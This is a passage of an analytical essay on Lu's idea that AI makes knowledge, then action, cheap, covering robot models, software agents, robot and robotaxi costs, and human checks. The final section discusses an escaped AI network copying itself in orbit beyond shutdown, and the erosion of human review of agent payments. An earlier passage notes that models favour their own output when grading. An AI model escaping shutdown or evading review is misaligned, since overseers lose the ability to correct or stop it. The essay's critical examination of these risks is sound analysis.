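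## Action as the next turning point, 2023 to 2026

In his Shanghai talk of spring 2023, Lu expected the cost of action to fall after the cost of knowledge. He named self-driving cars, robots and spatial computing, which Smart Era Software Development also lists. He asked the audience to imagine the same room in 20 years, with mechanical arms throughout and a button for jobs that in 2023 still required finding a person. This describes the finished result, around 2043, so the turning point would have to come earlier, just as the web spread more than a decade before most people carried a map on their phone. It is unclear whether Lu changed the forecast in his talks of 2024 to 2026.

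Cars and robots fit his definition of an action system, but spatial computing fits it poorly. Spatial computing devices, such as Apple's Vision Pro headset, place digital objects in the user's surroundings. A headset collects information about a room and displays additional information, but the wearer still has to do the work.

Smart Era Software Development explains that language models should help machines act because models that learn language first generalise better. Its example is a driver who recognises an elderly pedestrian. A car trained only on driving recordings learns about pedestrians from the ones its cameras have filmed. A model trained on text may also have learned what a white cane means, even if the cameras rarely recorded one.

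Google DeepMind tested this idea within months of Lu's talk. Its RT-2 model, announced in July 2023, started as a network trained on text and pictures from the web. The researchers trained it further on recordings of a robot arm, with each movement written as eight whole numbers for the hand's position, its rotation, the gripper and whether to stop. The network could then produce movements the same way it produced words. In situations the robot recordings did not cover, RT-2 succeeded 62 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for its predecessor, which had no comparable web training. The web data gave the robot no new movements, so it could pick out an unfamiliar object but handle it only in ways it had learned from the recordings.

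So Lu's reason holds up well for recognising and deciding, and less well for moving. At a Shanghai conference in September 2025, Wang Xingxing, founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, compared AI that does real work to uncultivated desert, though he expected explosive growth soon, according to the Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網 (2025). He said that robot data was hard to collect and often poor, and that developers struggled to match their models to a robot's controls.

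### A turning point for cognition

The note that ShanghaiTech University published in July 2026 draws on a forum the university held on 14 June. The note does not name a speaker, so the scheme it describes is best treated as a similar one in use in China rather than as Lu's own update. The scheme adds a turning point between knowledge and physical action.

| What becomes cheap | Lu's 2023 scheme | ShanghaiTech University, 2026 |
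|---|---|---|
| Information | 1995–96 | 1995 |
| Knowledge | 2022–23 | November 2022 |
| Cognition | Not separate | 24 November 2025 |
| Physical action | Everywhere in about 20 years | Turning point in about five years |

The two forecasts for physical action are compatible, because a turning point around 2031 would leave 12 years for the arms to reach Lu's room. The university gives no calculation to support its five-year forecast.

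Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025. ShanghaiTech University pairs this model with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which had been available for months. The university argues that earlier systems responded only when a person prompted them. It says the new ones could interpret vague requests, keep to a goal as conditions changed, break long jobs into steps, go back when a step failed and operate other software. It calls this a move from people driving AI to "AI driving AI" (AI驱动AI).

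Measurements show a more gradual change than an exact day suggests. The evaluation group METR found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that the length of software tasks leading models could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The day when agents became "capable" therefore depends on the length of task used to judge them.

The university also claims that the marginal cost of planning, long tasks and self-correction is approaching zero (趋于零). But it reports that Uber, Amazon and other companies used up their 2026 AI budgets within a few months, because they bought far more tokens after the cost of producing them fell by over 98 per cent. That can only happen if the cost still grows with use.

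### Where agents belong

Lu's examples of action in 2023 were physical, so it is unclear where software agents fit in his framework. Chinese writers have classified them in different ways. In *人工智能发展的一些观点* ("Some views on the development of AI"), Zhang Yaqin (2024), a former president of Baidu who worked there at the same time as Lu, put agents under "autonomous intelligence" and driverless cars and robots under "physical intelligence". Shen Yang, a professor at Tsinghua University, told the newspaper 环球时报 (Global Times, 2025) that some agents generate content and others carry out digital or physical operations.

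An agent counts as a whole system in the three-system framework. A programming agent uses the information system to read an error message, the model system to work out the likely cause, and the action system to edit a file. It then runs the program again to see whether the error has gone.

Software could carry out actions easily long before 2025. A short script could save a file or send a million emails at almost no cost, but somebody had to decide which file to change and what the emails should say. Agents improved mainly because their models got better at making such decisions over many steps. On this view, the university's turning point for cognition is a second stage of the change that Lu dated to 2022–23, and the framework does not need a fourth system.

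For the user, however, digital action has become cheap, whichever part of the technology improved. Someone who cannot program used to pay a programmer to build a booking form, and an agent can now build it for a few dollars. Shen's division is the most useful here because it groups software agents with robots, so one can ask what the next action costs in both cases.

### Checking an agent's work

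METR's measurements show that agents can finish longer tasks, but not how much help a customer would still need. ShanghaiTech University describes this as a gap between a technology's ceiling and its floor. Laboratories try to raise the ceiling, the best result the technology can achieve, while paying customers care about the floor, the quality it never falls below. An agent that finishes a task half the time has a low floor, however long the task is. The university says solutions that work in a closed laboratory run into trouble in real businesses, where unusual cases keep turning up.

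When a model's worst work is poor, somebody has to check every result. A company would like a model to do the checking too, but language models tend to favour their own output when they judge it against other work. If the same model writes and checks a report, it may approve work that a person would send back.

Programming is easier to check. A developer can write a set of automatic tests once and run it on every later change for almost nothing, so part of the cost of checking also becomes fixed. A research report has no such test, so a person has to read each one. Lu's rule therefore works best for digital tasks whose results software can check for correctness.

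### Robots and driverless taxis

Physical action has a setup cost for each new job and a running cost for each item. The setup cost remains high for most robots in use. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, reports that Chinese factories installed more industrial robots over five years than the rest of the world combined, but that most are fixed machines built for one purpose. An engineer has to program such a robot for its job and often fit it with a special gripper, so the total cost rises with every new job, as it did with language software before GPT-3.

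A general model for robots could bring the same saving as GPT-3 did. Google DeepMind took a step towards one in March 2025 with Gemini Robotics, which it trained mainly on data from a two-armed robot. The company reported that the model could learn some short new tasks from as few as 100 demonstrations. Collecting these is still a setup cost, but a small one compared with building a machine for the task. Google DeepMind also adapted the model to Apollo, a humanoid robot from the American company Apptronik.

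The running cost depends on what happens when the robot fails. In an illustrative example, a robot packs 96 per cent of 1,000 items correctly and leaves 40 failures for people to handle. A worker can pack an item by hand in 20 seconds, but needs five minutes to notice a failure, walk over and fix it. Packing all 1,000 items by hand would take 5 hours and 33 minutes.

| Success rate | Failures per 1,000 items | Time spent on failures | Share of the time needed by hand |
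|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 8 h 20 min | 150% |
| 96% | 40 | 3 h 20 min | 60% |
| 99% | 10 | 50 min | 15% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 5 min | 1.5% |

The robot creates more work than it saves at a 90 per cent success rate, but saves two-fifths of the labour at 96 per cent. Most of the remaining benefit comes from the next few percentage points. If each failure takes only 30 seconds to fix, though, the 40 failures take 20 minutes in total and 96 per cent is already good enough. A factory manager cannot tell from the success rate alone which case applies.

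If the robot costs $30,000, lasts for 12,000 working hours and takes 40 seconds per item, it adds $28 to the cost of packing 1,000 items. With the worker at $30 an hour, the failures add another $100, so the total is $128, compared with $167 by hand. The factory saves almost a quarter, but each item still costs about 13 cents however many it packs. Once this robot is busy all day, packing more items requires another robot, whereas a map service can give the same map to a billion people.

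The main difficulty with extending the cost rule to physical action is that the cost can remain mostly marginal even if it falls far below that of human labour. A shared model can turn much of the setup cost into a fixed cost, and mass production can make the machines cheaper, but machines still wear out and use electricity, and more work still requires more machines.

The Chinese robotaxi company Pony.ai reported in its third-quarter 2025 results that its newest vehicles in Guangzhou had reached break-even per vehicle, with an average of 23 rides and 299 yuan (about $42) of net revenue a day. That is 13 yuan a ride, and at break-even nearly all of it goes to the costs of running the vehicle, which include depreciation, charging, insurance and remote support staff. Removing the driver removed one large marginal cost but left these. Software development is an additional cost, but unlike the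 others it can be spread over more cars.

Making rides cheaper to provide does not always lower fares. The price-comparison company Obi found that a Waymo ride in San Francisco cost $20.43 on average in spring 2025, compared with $15.58 for an Uber with a human driver. Waymo had willing customers but few cars, so its fares are poor evidence of its costs.

In 2026 it was still unclear whether humanoid robots could even cover their costs. In April CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster's international channel, quoted Xu Ningyi, founder of Huixi Intelligence, as calling 2026 a critical year for finding out whether robots with general abilities could pay for themselves. In the same report, the robot maker AGIBOT said it expected companies that could deliver repeatedly and at scale to do better than those with the most impressive demonstrations.

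### Control over cheap action

Lu's definitions include little about safety. No part of the framework checks whether a system's purpose is good or stops the action if it is not. The summary by Smart Era Software Development mentions alignment, the effort to make an AI system pursue what people want, in three places, as a step in training GPT models, as a field in which early companies can set the standards, and as a possible speciality for small firms. It is unclear how Lu would control machines that act at low cost.

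ShanghaiTech University considers the loss of control over AI a serious danger, but one that would arise in space. It expects AI to need more energy than the Earth's surface can supply, which would push computing into orbit. It argues that people can always cut the power to an escaped system on Earth, but could not do so with a solar-powered network in orbit that could maintain and copy itself. It gives engineers nothing to build or test as a last line of defence, recommending human goodness over more elaborate technical safeguards and advising people to "always choose kindness" (永远选择善良).

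The confidence about Earth is also too high, because cutting the power works only if somebody notices the problem in time and can do without everything else that runs on the same computers. By the university's dates, agents have been acting inside companies' software since 2025, so the problem arises long before any network in orbit.

The cost rule adds a more ordinary danger, which neither Smart Era Software Development nor ShanghaiTech University discusses. Suppose an agent can prepare a payment to a supplier at a cost of two cents, and a clerk on $30 an hour spends two minutes approving it. Her check costs $1, or 98 per cent of the total. As the agent gets cheaper, her share of the cost grows and the company has more reason to cut it, although she is the only person who looks at each payment. The company could ask her to approve only payments above $1,000, which would save most of her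 time. But an agent that misreads one rule can repeat the mistake in every payment it makes, and 10,000 wrong payments of $900 would total $9 million, none of which she would review.
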